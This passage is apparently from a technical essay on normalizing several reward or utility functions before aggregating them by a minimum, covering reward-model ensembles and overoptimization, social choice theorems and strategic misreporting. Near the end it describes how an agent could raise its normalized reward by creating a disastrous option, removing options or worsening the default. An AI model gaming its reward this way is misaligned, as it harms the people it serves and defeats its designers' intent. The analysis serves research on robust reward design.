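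If a reward model fits this share exactly, it learns the gap whose σ equals the share. With 25% of the labels flipped, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.47, a gap of 2 becomes 0.80 and a gap of 4 becomes 1.05. No learned gap can exceed log 3, or about 1.10, because even a perfect answer beats a terrible one in only 75% of the labels. Noise shrinks small gaps by about half and large ones by much more, so multiplying every gap by the same factor can't restore the original scale.

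If annotators all prefer the same answer in every pair, multiplying the reward gaps by a larger number always improves the fit. The length of training and the limits of the network then determine the unit of the learned reward.

Errors in harmlessness labels can reverse a cautious choice. Suppose answer P scores −1 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and answer Q scores 1 and −2. The minimums are −1 and −2, so the agent gives P. If a quarter of the harmlessness labels are flipped, P's harmlessness score falls to 0.47 and Q's rises to −0.80, which makes Q look less harmful than it is. The minimums are now −1 and −0.80, so the agent gives Q, the more harmful answer.

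The unit of reward may even vary within one model. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula gives stronger training updates to pairs of answers that the network represents as very different than to pairs it represents as similar, even when the network is equally wrong about both. In a standard test set, pairs that differ by one reasoning error had the most similar representations and got the weakest updates. The paper's remedy scales updates down for dissimilar pairs and up for similar ones, and it raised accuracy on the reasoning questions by more than 5%. It makes learning more even within one model but doesn't align the reward scales of different models.

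### Two tests of ensembles

Two studies from 2023 tested the minimum on ensembles of five reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It scored pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, learned from the resulting preferences. The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the pairs mislabelled.

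They then optimized answers against the ensemble and checked the results with the gold model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. With n as large as 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, showed no overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the gold score falls. Taking the mean alone showed overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues explain that one model that overrates an answer can raise the mean, but can't raise the minimum as long as another model scores the answer correctly.

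A percentage gain in reward depends on where the reward's zero is. A rise from 1 to 1.75 is a gain of 75%, but if every gold score were 1 point higher, the same improvement would be 37.5%. The rules differ less in win rate, which doesn't depend on the zero. With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance rule. The rules differed more under reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, where the mean won 50.8% of the time and the minimum 57.9%.

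Reinforcement learning also optimized the reward more strongly than sampling did. Taking the minimum reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, but eliminating it required a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with the minimum, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues describe no step for aligning their models' zeros, in either the method or the appendices. They take the minimum of the five scores directly. Their results suggest that the offsets were small, since with large offsets the minimum would have come from a single model on each prompt and gained little. Small offsets are also plausible given the usual design, which Xie and colleagues describe, where the score is a weighted sum of the network's internal features plus a constant. The constant cancels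 in every comparison, so training on comparisons doesn't push it away from its starting value. Models that start from the same pretrained network may also keep similar features. These factors don't guarantee that the zeros agree, and agreement would be less likely among models with different origins.

Eisenstein and colleagues did align the zeros, and used real human preferences for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. They pretrained five networks from scratch, each with a different random seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each network five times. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives the win rates of such ensembles against the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model. The language model returned the best of 64 summaries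 or 32 dialogue replies.

| Rule | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Dialogue, smallest models | Dialogue, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

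They concluded that the minimum was worse overall than the alternatives. The gaps are small, though, and the minimum beat the mean for summaries with the smallest models. They suggest that disagreement between models may matter more in that case. Their detailed reinforcement learning results cover the other three rules but not the minimum.

The disagreement with Coste and colleagues may come from how hard each study optimized. Best-of-n sampling moves the answers away from the original model by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples and 8.4 for 12,500. For Coste and colleagues, the mean failed only under noise and strong optimization, and sampling never optimized that strongly on the summaries and dialogues. Neither paper reports the minimum both with and without aligned zeros, so their results don't show how much the alignment itself helps.

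### Errors that every model shares

Aligning the zeros can't help when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so even the lowest score was high.

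Different random seeds produced candidates that were too similar. On summarization, two of the largest reward models ranked the same answer best out of 16 only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 57% of the time if it was the same. But even the models with different pretraining gave longer summaries higher scores. This is another form of the missing-candidate problem, since no rule for combining five such models will favor a short summary.

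Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, concluded that a developer should keep the language model away from answers that the reward model can't judge. Their reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving answers made of familiar word choices, but on only 58.10% when the answers contained choices unsupported by its training data. During reinforcement learning, they assigned unsupported choices the lowest possible value and left other values unchanged. They object that ensembles and similar methods also lower the scores of familiar answers that need no caution.

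### Offsets that change from state to state

When an agent acts in several steps, each situation, or state, can have its own offset. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. It then adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole course of events, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, with matching discounts. If the potential is zero at the end, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. From any later state s, the expected total changes by −Φ(s), which plays the role that C(x) played for a prompt.

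If a cautious agent adds up each candidate's rewards over the whole route and then takes the minimum, shaping leaves it with one unknown constant per candidate. Taking the minimum at each step, as the Lavaland robot did, is riskier because shaping can change which route the agent takes. Suppose a route has two steps, each worth 3 on both H and V, while a rival route has two steps, each worth 2.5 on both. With γ = 1, the per-step minimums add up to 6 and 5, so the agent takes the first route. If H is then given a potential of 2 at the first route's halfway state, H's rewards on that route become 5 and 1, which still total 6. But the per-step minimums are now 3 and 1, a total of 4, so the agent takes the rival route. The same change wouldn't affect an agent that took the minimum over whole routes.

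Researchers have developed canonical forms that give the same result for every shaped version of a reward function. One is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its adjusted reward is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken, and the capital letters stand for actions and states drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If S and S′ have the same distribution, all the potentials cancel. EPIC then compares two adjusted rewards by their correlation, which ignores the unit.

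STARC, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a family of such methods. One version takes the value of each action in a state and subtracts the state's value under a reference policy. Shaping lowers both values by Φ(s), so the subtraction cancels its effect. The method then divides the result by a measure of its overall size, which removes the unit.

EPIC and STARC measure how far apart two reward functions are, but their canonical forms could also be used to normalize rewards before taking a minimum. With the STARC version, the adjusted rewards along a route add up to the route's total reward minus the total expected under the reference policy from the same start. Taking the minimum of these sums across reward functions then compares each function's gain over the reference policy, divided by its size measure. The canonical form removes the arbitrary potentials, but the result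 now depends on the designer's choice of reference policy and size measure.

### Scoring answers against a reference answer

A language model's developer can remove the prompt constant in a similar way, by subtracting the score of a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of this directly, and they use its logarithm as the reward:

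u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The transformed score is −log(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))), an unweighted soft-minimum of the gain r − r_ref and 0. It is close to 0 for an answer far better than the reference and close to r − r_ref for one far worse, so extra gains above the reference add little. In one of the paper's examples, one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw scores can multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

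Wang and colleagues combine several qualities by adding up the transformed rewards. If judgements of the qualities are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The two answers' raw scores have equal sums. Their probabilities of being good on both qualities are 81% and about 45%, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer, as the minimum would be.

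In the running example, this rule has the same weakness as the minimum. With A, B or C as the reference answer, it picks that answer. The researchers usually chose a percentile of the original model's answers instead. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt, and for harmlessness alone, a polite refusal. When they combined the two, they started from the median on each. But in one test, a weighted sum of raw scores had worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so there they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. A lower reference is easier to satisfy, and once it is satisfied, training concentrates on the other quality. Choosing the reference therefore has a similar effect to choosing a weight, as moving a zero did with the soft-minimum.

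In tests with a small reward model and two automatic judges, the transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones at every distance from the original model. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, because a constant shift per prompt doesn't change which answer a single reward model scores higher. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, using the raw scores' arbitrary zero as the reference, did worse than no transformation. The log-sigmoid made the results depend on where zero was, so the developer had to set it deliberately to benefit.

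### Rescaling the objectives in soft-maximin agents

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) tests how a change of unit affects agents whose objectives already have a meaningful zero. Its functions preserve the sign of each objective so that an agent can compare each action with doing nothing, which scores 0. The agents had a primary objective, such as delivering bottles, and an alignment objective, which penalized side effects such as broken bottles. In the preprint, Smith and colleagues multiplied one objective at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100 and recorded the average score over 5,000 rounds of learning.

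The table shows the results for the function that takes the logarithm of gains and the exponential of losses. In the second task, Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner.

| Task | Rescaled objective | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | Primary | 5.51 | 6.43 | 6.54 | 6.51 | 6.40 |
| Breakable bottles | Alignment | 1.38 | 1.88 | 6.54 | 4.44 | −3.49 |
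| Sokoban | Primary | 10.86 | 5.97 | −10.29 | −11.05 | −10.97 |
| Sokoban | Alignment | −14.97 | −14.98 | −10.29 | 10.92 | 3.76 |

In the bottles task, changing the unit of the primary objective hardly mattered, partly because the logarithm makes the unit of large gains nearly irrelevant. The alignment objective is never positive, so it always goes through the exponential, where a factor of 100 turns modest losses into enormous ones. With that factor applied, the agent's score fell below zero. In Sokoban, the agent did poorly with the original units and succeeded only after the side effects counted for more.

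Dividing the primary objective by 10 has the same effect on a plain sum of the two objectives as multiplying the alignment objective by 10, and the linear agent scored −14.95 in Sokoban in both cases. The soft-maximin agent scored 5.97 when the primary objective was divided and 10.92 when the alignment objective was multiplied. Its curves have a fixed bend near zero, so the absolute size of each objective matters as well as their ratio.

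The published paper claims only relative robustness to changes of scale, which fits these numbers. The agents differed little once learning had finished, so the results mostly describe mistakes made during learning. The score also counted one unit of the alignment objective as 10 to 50 units of the primary one, depending on the task, a weighting the researchers call arbitrary.

### Reward models for groups of people

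Candidate reward functions can also represent people who disagree. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains one language model to maximize the average reward of the group with the lowest average. The aim is fairness, since a single reward model fitted to everyone mostly reflects the majority.

The minimum here comes after an average over prompts, so the constants C(x) combine into a single offset for each group. Suppose one language model gives the majority an average reward of 1 and the minority 0.5, and another gives them 0.4 and 1.5. The first has the higher minimum. Adding 1 to every score in the majority's reward model doesn't change its predictions about preferences, but the averages become 2 and 0.5 for the first model and 1.4 and 1.5 for the second, so the second now has the higher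 minimum. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends on the offsets as well as on how well the model serves each group.

Subtracting each group's average reward for the language model as it was before training makes the minimum compare gains, but it doesn't put the groups' rewards on the same scale. A group whose members contradict one another gets a compressed scale, as it would with noisy labels. Training on the minimum can therefore neglect a divided group when it is losing, because its losses look small, and favour it when every group is gaining, because its small gains make it look worst off.

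### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one way to normalize several rewards before taking a worst case. One common approach is to rate every quality on the same scale from the start. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, had a language model rate answers from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and trained a reward model to predict all ten ratings. These ratings have the same limits, but a 0.6 for privacy need not be as good as a 0.6 for avoiding discrimination.

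One approach rates answers against several rules and combines the ratings with a weighted sum, not a minimum. Rules whose ratings were spread evenly over the scale (high entropy) were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. In one dataset, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96. The approach therefore gives such rules less weight. This often has a similar effect to variance normalization, which also shrinks widely spread scores, but the aim is to favor reliable rules, not to give all rules equal influence. A rule that rates nearly every answer 1 has very low entropy and gets a large weight, which does little harm in a sum because it adds almost the same amount to every answer.

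The 2026 methods of Zou et al. and Liu et al. do use a worst case, and both normalize explicitly. Their normalization is statistical, so it depends on a distribution of outcomes.

The choice of distribution matters more when the language model is still learning. If a developer recomputes the average and spread from the model's latest answers, the scale moves as the model changes. Suppose training makes every answer to a prompt more harmful by the same amount. The average harmlessness score falls by that amount too, so the standardized scores stay the same and the minimum doesn't reflect the added harm. The decline would show up if the statistics were computed once, from the original model's answers or from the training pairs as in Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty. But a fixed scale describes the model's answers less well as they move away from the ones used to compute it.

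## Whether any normalization is neutral or safe from manipulation

Each way of normalizing candidate utility functions has required choosing something, such as a reference point, an option set, a distribution of outcomes or a pair of familiar cases. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen proved theorems that limit how far any method can avoid such choices. They were studying how a society could rank its options using its members' preferences, but the proofs don't require the members to be people, so the theorems also apply to candidate utility functions.

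### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, sets the two theorems side by side. Suppose there are at least two candidates and three options, and a rule turns the candidates' utilities into one ranking of the options. We might want the rule to meet these conditions:

- Universal domain: it works whatever the candidates' utilities are.
- Weak Pareto: if every candidate prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
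- Non-dictatorship: no single candidate settles the ranking regardless of the others.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks two options depends only on the candidates' utilities for those two.
- Non-comparability: rewriting any candidate's numbers without changing its preferences leaves the ranking as it was.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions if each candidate's numbers show only the order of its preferences. Sen proved in 1970 that this is still true if the numbers also show how large one gap between options is compared with another for the same candidate, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do.

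Independence requires the rule to rank any two options using only their own scores. Suppose V gives A and B the scores 9 and 6. With another zero and unit, those scores become 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, or any other pair in the same order, so two scores alone show only which option V prefers. To tell whether the gap between A and B is large for V, we have to compare it with another gap, such as the one between B and C, but independence forbids the rule to use C's score. Sen's extra information is then useless, and Arrow's theorem applies.

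Sen avoided Arrow's impossibility result by assuming that some comparisons between candidates are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, units and zeros. A weighted average needs comparable units, while a minimum needs only comparable levels when outcomes are certain. If we square every raw score in the running example, the lowest scores become 4, 36 and 1, and B still wins. The averages become 42.5, 36 and 50.5, so an equally weighted average switches from B to C. A minimum thus requires less knowledge of each candidate than an average does, but someone must still place all the candidates' scores in a single order. If that can be done, the minimum meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

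### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Normalization tries to derive comparisons between candidates from the candidates' own numbers. Changing a candidate's unit or zero then doesn't affect the result, so by Sen's theorem the method has to violate one of the other conditions, usually independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With options A, B, C and D, where D scores 2 on H and 0 on V, the range-normalized minimum ranks B above A. If D's score on H falls to −70 and all other scores stay the same, including those for A and B, the ranking of A and B reverses. This happens because H's range depends on its score for D. Normalizations that use an average or a variance over the option set also depend on that score.

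Rules that use only rankings have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Borda count, which here gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second place, and so on. Fifteen voters rank x, y, z and w. One ranks them y, x, z, w, six rank them x, z, w, y, and eight rank them z, x, y, w. Option z beats x by 52 points to 51. If the lone voter submits x, y, w, z instead, x beats z by 52 to 51, although no voter has changed the order of x and z. The lone voter prefers x to z, and so gains from submitting a false ballot.

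Most social choice theorists now see comparing people's welfare and giving up independence as two separate ways to escape Arrow's result. Baccelli argues that they are less separate than they look, because giving up independence allows comparisons that the condition had ruled out. Range normalization, for example, gives A for V and C for H the same score of 1 without any test of whether A is as good for V as C is for H.

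A method can still limit how many other options its ranking depends on. Nash's product of gains ranks two agreements using only the parties' utilities for those two and for the disagreement point, because each party's unit cancels. A minimum also needs units, so it requires two fixed outcomes, one to set the zero and one to set the unit. Adding or removing other options then doesn't change how two options rank. But choosing the two outcomes means treating each as equally good for every candidate, which is the kind of comparison that normalization was supposed to replace.

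### Armstrong's case for averaging instead

If the comparisons have to come from outside knowledge, a minimum may not be the best way to use it. Armstrong argues in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart* that a designer needs a reason to prefer a minimum, presumably some situation in which an average would lose a lot of value. Once the designer can describe that situation, they can estimate how bad it is and how much value to give up to avoid it, and build those estimates into the average as a steep penalty. If the reason is a theorem that limits how badly a minimum can do, the designer can use the theorem to build a better average too.

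Other gains can then outweigh the danger in an average, but not in a minimum. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion variables, only one of which is essential, with no way to tell which. Maximizing the minimum rules out letting any of them fall below zero, whatever the gain, while maximizing the average allows the loss of one variable, as a tiny chance of disaster, if the gain is large enough.

He considers the practical reply that people who try to write down all their trade-offs may outsmart themselves, so a crude minimum is safer. He doubts this because the minimum's failures are so obvious. But he admits that his comparison was unfair, since he built his average carefully and then simply took a hard minimum over the same functions. A minimum built with equal care would look much like his average. He says the argument is not fully proven.

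The minimax theorem that Syed and Schapire used implies that if an agent can randomize, and averages over chance before taking the minimum, its choice also maximizes some weighted average of the scores. With the raw scores, the minimum picks B, as does a weighted average that puts between 3/7 and 5/9 on H. After V's scores are multiplied by 10, the minimum picks C, as does a weighted average of the original scores that puts more than 5/9 on H. Changing V's unit therefore has the same effect as becoming more confident in H, so justifying the scales amounts to justifying a set of weights.

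However, those weights depend on the available options and need not match anyone's beliefs. In the commenter's landmine example, the opponent has a limited number of mines, some of which may be duds, and wants to make it as likely as possible that the vehicle sets one off. Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which explodes half the time when a vehicle drives over it. A driver who thinks there is a 60% chance that the mine is on the north road, and averages over that belief, will go south every time. An opponent who expects this will mine the south road, and the chance of an explosion will be 50%. If the driver tosses a coin instead, the chance is 25% wherever the mine is. Taking the worst case gives the driver a reason to toss the coin, but no fixed belief does, since even a driver who thinks both roads are equally risky has no reason to prefer the coin toss to either road.

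This is a good argument for a minimum, but it applies most clearly where normalization isn't needed. The driver's candidates are guesses about where the mine is, and a single utility function measures the damage under all of them. But an opponent trying to do the most damage to an agent undecided between H and V would first need an exchange rate between lost happiness and lost videos.

### Lying about a utility function

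An opponent can also manipulate the scales. Suppose a panel of ordinary people supplies H's scores and a video company supplies V's. The system has another option, E, which scores 5 on H and 7.5 on V. The company knows the panel's scores and considers reporting B's score on V as 3 instead of 6.

| Option | H, normalized | V, honest report | Lowest | V, false report | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
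| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.375 | 0.8125 | 0.375 | 0.8125 | 0.375 |

An honest report leads the agent to pick B, which is worth 6 to the company, while the false report leads it to pick E, which is worth 7.5. Range normalization didn't prevent the manipulation because the company left V's best and worst scores unchanged, so the scale stayed the same.

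This particular lie fails if the agent can randomize, because the best lottery is then about 70% E and 30% C. That lottery leaves out B, so reporting a lower score for B changes nothing. But the company can report 3 for B and 6.1 for E. The agent then chooses a lottery with about 79% on E, which raises V's true expected score from 5.5 to 6.1. For H, E is as good as a gamble with a 62.5% chance of A and a 37.5% chance of C. V's true scores make E much better than this gamble, and the company gets a better deal by reporting scores that make E only slightly better.

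Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* shows that no clever choice of rule removes the problem. Take any rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome or lottery and treats two parties alike when their positions are symmetrical. His proof uses two situations, each with five options:

| Option | True utilities, first situation | True utilities, second situation | Reported utilities, both situations |
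|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both parties are honest, the rule must give each of them 0.95 in the first situation and 0.55 in the second. If the second party lies about option 2 in the first situation, and the first party lies about options 2 and 4 in the second, the reports are identical, so the rule must make the same choice in both. The only Pareto-optimal choices on those reports are mixtures of options 1 and 2 or of options 2 and 3. If the rule gives option 1 any probability, the second party gains by lying in the first situation, because option 1 is worth 1 to it and option 2 is worth at least 0.95. Otherwise the first party gains by lying in the second situation, because options 2 and 3 are each worth at least 0.6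 to it.

The proof shows only that some lie benefits the liar in some situation. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, examined how much a liar could gain under three rules: the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and his own mutual-worth rule, which puts each party's default outcome at 0 and its best outcome at 1 and maximizes the sum. Under any of them, a party that knows everyone's preferences can get any admissible outcome it wants by lying. For the first two rules, an outcome is admissible if both parties prefer it to the default. For the mutual-worth rule, its combined score must be higher than the default's.

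The liar claims that every admissible outcome except the one it wants is worse than the default. Suppose the default is what would happen without the system, which is worth 2 on H and 0 on V. Without lotteries, the Nash solution with honest scores is B, where the product of the gains is 4 × 6 = 24, against 3 × 7.5 = 22.5 for E. If the company claims that it would rather have no system than B or C, E is the only outcome left that improves on the default for both sides. An objective default doesn't prevent this, because the company lies only about the other outcomes. When lotteries are possible, the company has to exaggerate more, so that even a small chance of B or C looks unacceptable. Under the other two rules, it also has to keep its best score unchanged, which it can do by claiming to love something that the panel hates.

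If both sides lie like this, they usually end up with the default. Armstrong thinks the result counts most against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. That rule gives up maximizing anything in order to be fair, yet an honest party may get barely more than the default and believe it was treated fairly.

His follow-up, *Lying in negotiations*, extends the result to every bargaining rule. An honest party's outcome depends on whom it bargains with, and a liar who knows the honest party's utilities can get any of the possible outcomes by imitating the right partner. Rules that allow larger gains from trade make more outcomes reachable, which gives a liar more options.

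### What happens when both sides distort

Economists studied the same problem decades earlier and often reached milder conclusions. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) works through an example in which a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates with it over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. Each side declares a utility function, and the Nash solution sets the tariff.

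| Country declares | Union declares 1 − t | Union declares √(1 − t) | Union declares 2(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| √t | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The country gets a higher tariff by declaring the utility t than by declaring √t, whatever the Union declares, even if √t is its true utility. The square root flattens as t rises, which represents aversion to risk, and the Nash solution gives a risk-averse party less. The Union likewise does better by declaring 1 − t than √(1 − t). Neither party gains by doubling all its utilities, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the unit or zero of either utility function. But a party can still gain by misrepresenting the relative sizes of the gaps between its utilities.

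Kıbrıs credits the general result to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). Under the Nash solution, each party does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function consistent with its preference ordering, whatever the other does. If the parties are dividing a single good, both declare linear utility functions and each gets half.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people dividing several goods under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If both misreport their utilities strategically, they can reach roughly the division they would get if each had the same budget and bought goods at market prices. This division depends on their true preferences, not on which of these rules is used. So although the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules normalize utilities differently,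 the difference may matter little when both people misreport.

Lying does less damage here than in Armstrong's examples because the parties are limited in what they can claim. Everyone knows that the country wants a higher tariff, and Sobel's people can submit only utility functions that rise with the amount of each good, but Armstrong's liar can claim to prefer no deal to a good one. A designer who knows how a group ranks its options can rule out many false reports, but not the lie that reduced B to 3, which leaves V's ranking of A, E, B and C unchanged.

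### Rules that leave no reason to lie

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule that always picks a single winner, and can pick at least three different ones, is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers rules that use chance. Drawing a ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategy-proof, and so is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that when voters submit rankings without ties, every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules in which either one voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win. If the rule must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below another, only random dictatorships remain,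 in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator.

Gibbard's rules use only rankings. Aanund Hylland showed, in an unpublished paper, that rules using the strength of preferences have no more room to avoid manipulation. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, by Dutta, Peters and Arunava Sen (2005), gives a simpler proof. Its voters report utilities on a scale where the worst option is 0 and the best is 1, which is range normalization. With three or more options, a rule that always adopts a unanimous favourite is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. So if such a rule depends on B's normalized score, as minimum aggregation does, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. The paper also finds other strategy-proof rules when different utilities must differ by at least some fixed step, but these approach random dictatorship as the step shrinks.

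Random dictatorship ignores compromises. In an example by Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters have 1,000 different favourites but the same second choice, which has no chance of winning. With A, B and C, a random dictator that gives H and V equal chances picks A or C, for an average of 6 on H and 5 on V. B is worth 6 on both, so it is as good as the lottery on H and better on V. By a corollary of Gibbard's theorem, only a plain dictatorship is strategy-proof if the lottery must never be worse for everyone than some other lottery.

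The bigger problem for a cautious agent is that half the time it would pursue one candidate's favourite option and ignore the other candidate. If the video farm were available, the agent would build it half the time, even though it scores −10 on H. Ties are another problem, and they are common. H, for example, gives different file formats the same score. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no version of the rule that allows for ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness.

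Armstrong's method in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* uses a random dictator only to set the scales, and he warns that this loses the random dictator's immunity to lying. A commenter explains how a party could exploit the method if each party submits the option it would choose as dictator. Suppose that, among options A, B, C and D, the company submits D, the disaster, instead of A. The random dictator now appears to choose C and D half the time each, which is worth −30 on H and 0.5 on V. The lowest normalized scores become 0.8 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.06 for C, so the agent picks A instead of B. The company gains 3 points on V, and the agent never carries out D.

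### Who could manipulate an artificial agent

The people whose judgements train a reward model are the most obvious potential manipulators, since H and V are functions with no interests of their own. Random disagreement between these people compresses the scale the model learns. A group that agrees in advance to answer every comparison the same way avoids this compression, without necessarily giving any false answers, and the model may learn even larger gaps than the group's members feel. If the zero lies in the middle of the scores, whatever the group dislikes then falls further below zero and sets the minimum more often.

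Anyone who can add a candidate to the list has even more power. Suppose all scores run from 0 to 1, and someone adds a candidate K that scores 1 for A and E and 0 for B and C. The lowest scores for A, B and C are now 0, so E wins, just as it did when the company lied about V. K may be absurd, but a hard minimum ignores how probable it is. A flawed learning process that produced K would do the same damage by accident.

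A soft-minimum on a 0–1 scale offers some protection, because no score can be more than 1 below another. But an improbable candidate can have more influence as the soft-minimum gets sharper. Suppose H and V share almost all the probability equally, and K has one millionth. With b = 10, B scores 0.54 and E scores 0.44, so K has almost no effect. With b = 50, B falls to 0.28 and E scores 0.39, so the option K ranks higher wins.

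The agent may also be able to change its own scale. Suppose its reward in training is its lowest range-normalized score, computed from the options currently available. With A, B and C, it can get at most 0.5, by choosing B. If it builds the system that makes D possible, it can get 0.9 by choosing A. Its reward rises even though people end up with less happiness and there is now a way to make them suffer terribly. An agent that minimizes regret instead has an incentive to remove options. B's largest regret is 4, and it falls to 3 if the agent makes C impossible and to 0 if the agent makes A impossible too. If the reference point is what would happen without the agent, the agent can raise its scores by making sure that things would go badly in its absence.

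Even if the agent understands none of this, training will reinforce any exploratory action that happens to raise the reward by changing the option set. An agent that judges its plans by a scale fixed beforehand has no such incentive. On the original 0–1 scale, D would score −9 on H, and building it would not help A.

Someone who only lists the options can also influence the result. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that methods that must enumerate the possible actions are open to "adversarial enumeration". Someone could list ten file formats for A, which made A win under variance normalization, either by accident or on purpose.

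### Partial defences

Fixing the normalization in advance stops the agent and others from changing the scale by adding or removing options. The false report about B would still work, because it didn't change the scale. Fixing the normalization early also prevents anyone from revising it in light of later evidence. Another commenter on the same essay recommends nearly the opposite for moral theories, with only a partial bargain between them now and most of the negotiation left until people understand aggregation better. Waiting leaves more room to revise the scale, but it also gives anyone who wants to influence it more time.

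In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong suggests three other defences, which concern information. The first is to find out what the other party really values, for example by inspecting its code or history. This suits learned reward functions, which a developer can evaluate on any outcome, although doing so doesn't reveal whether the annotators were honest. The second is to hide one's own utilities, and the third is to deal with many parties at once, so that no single false report works against them all. A commenter adds that all three are common in practice.

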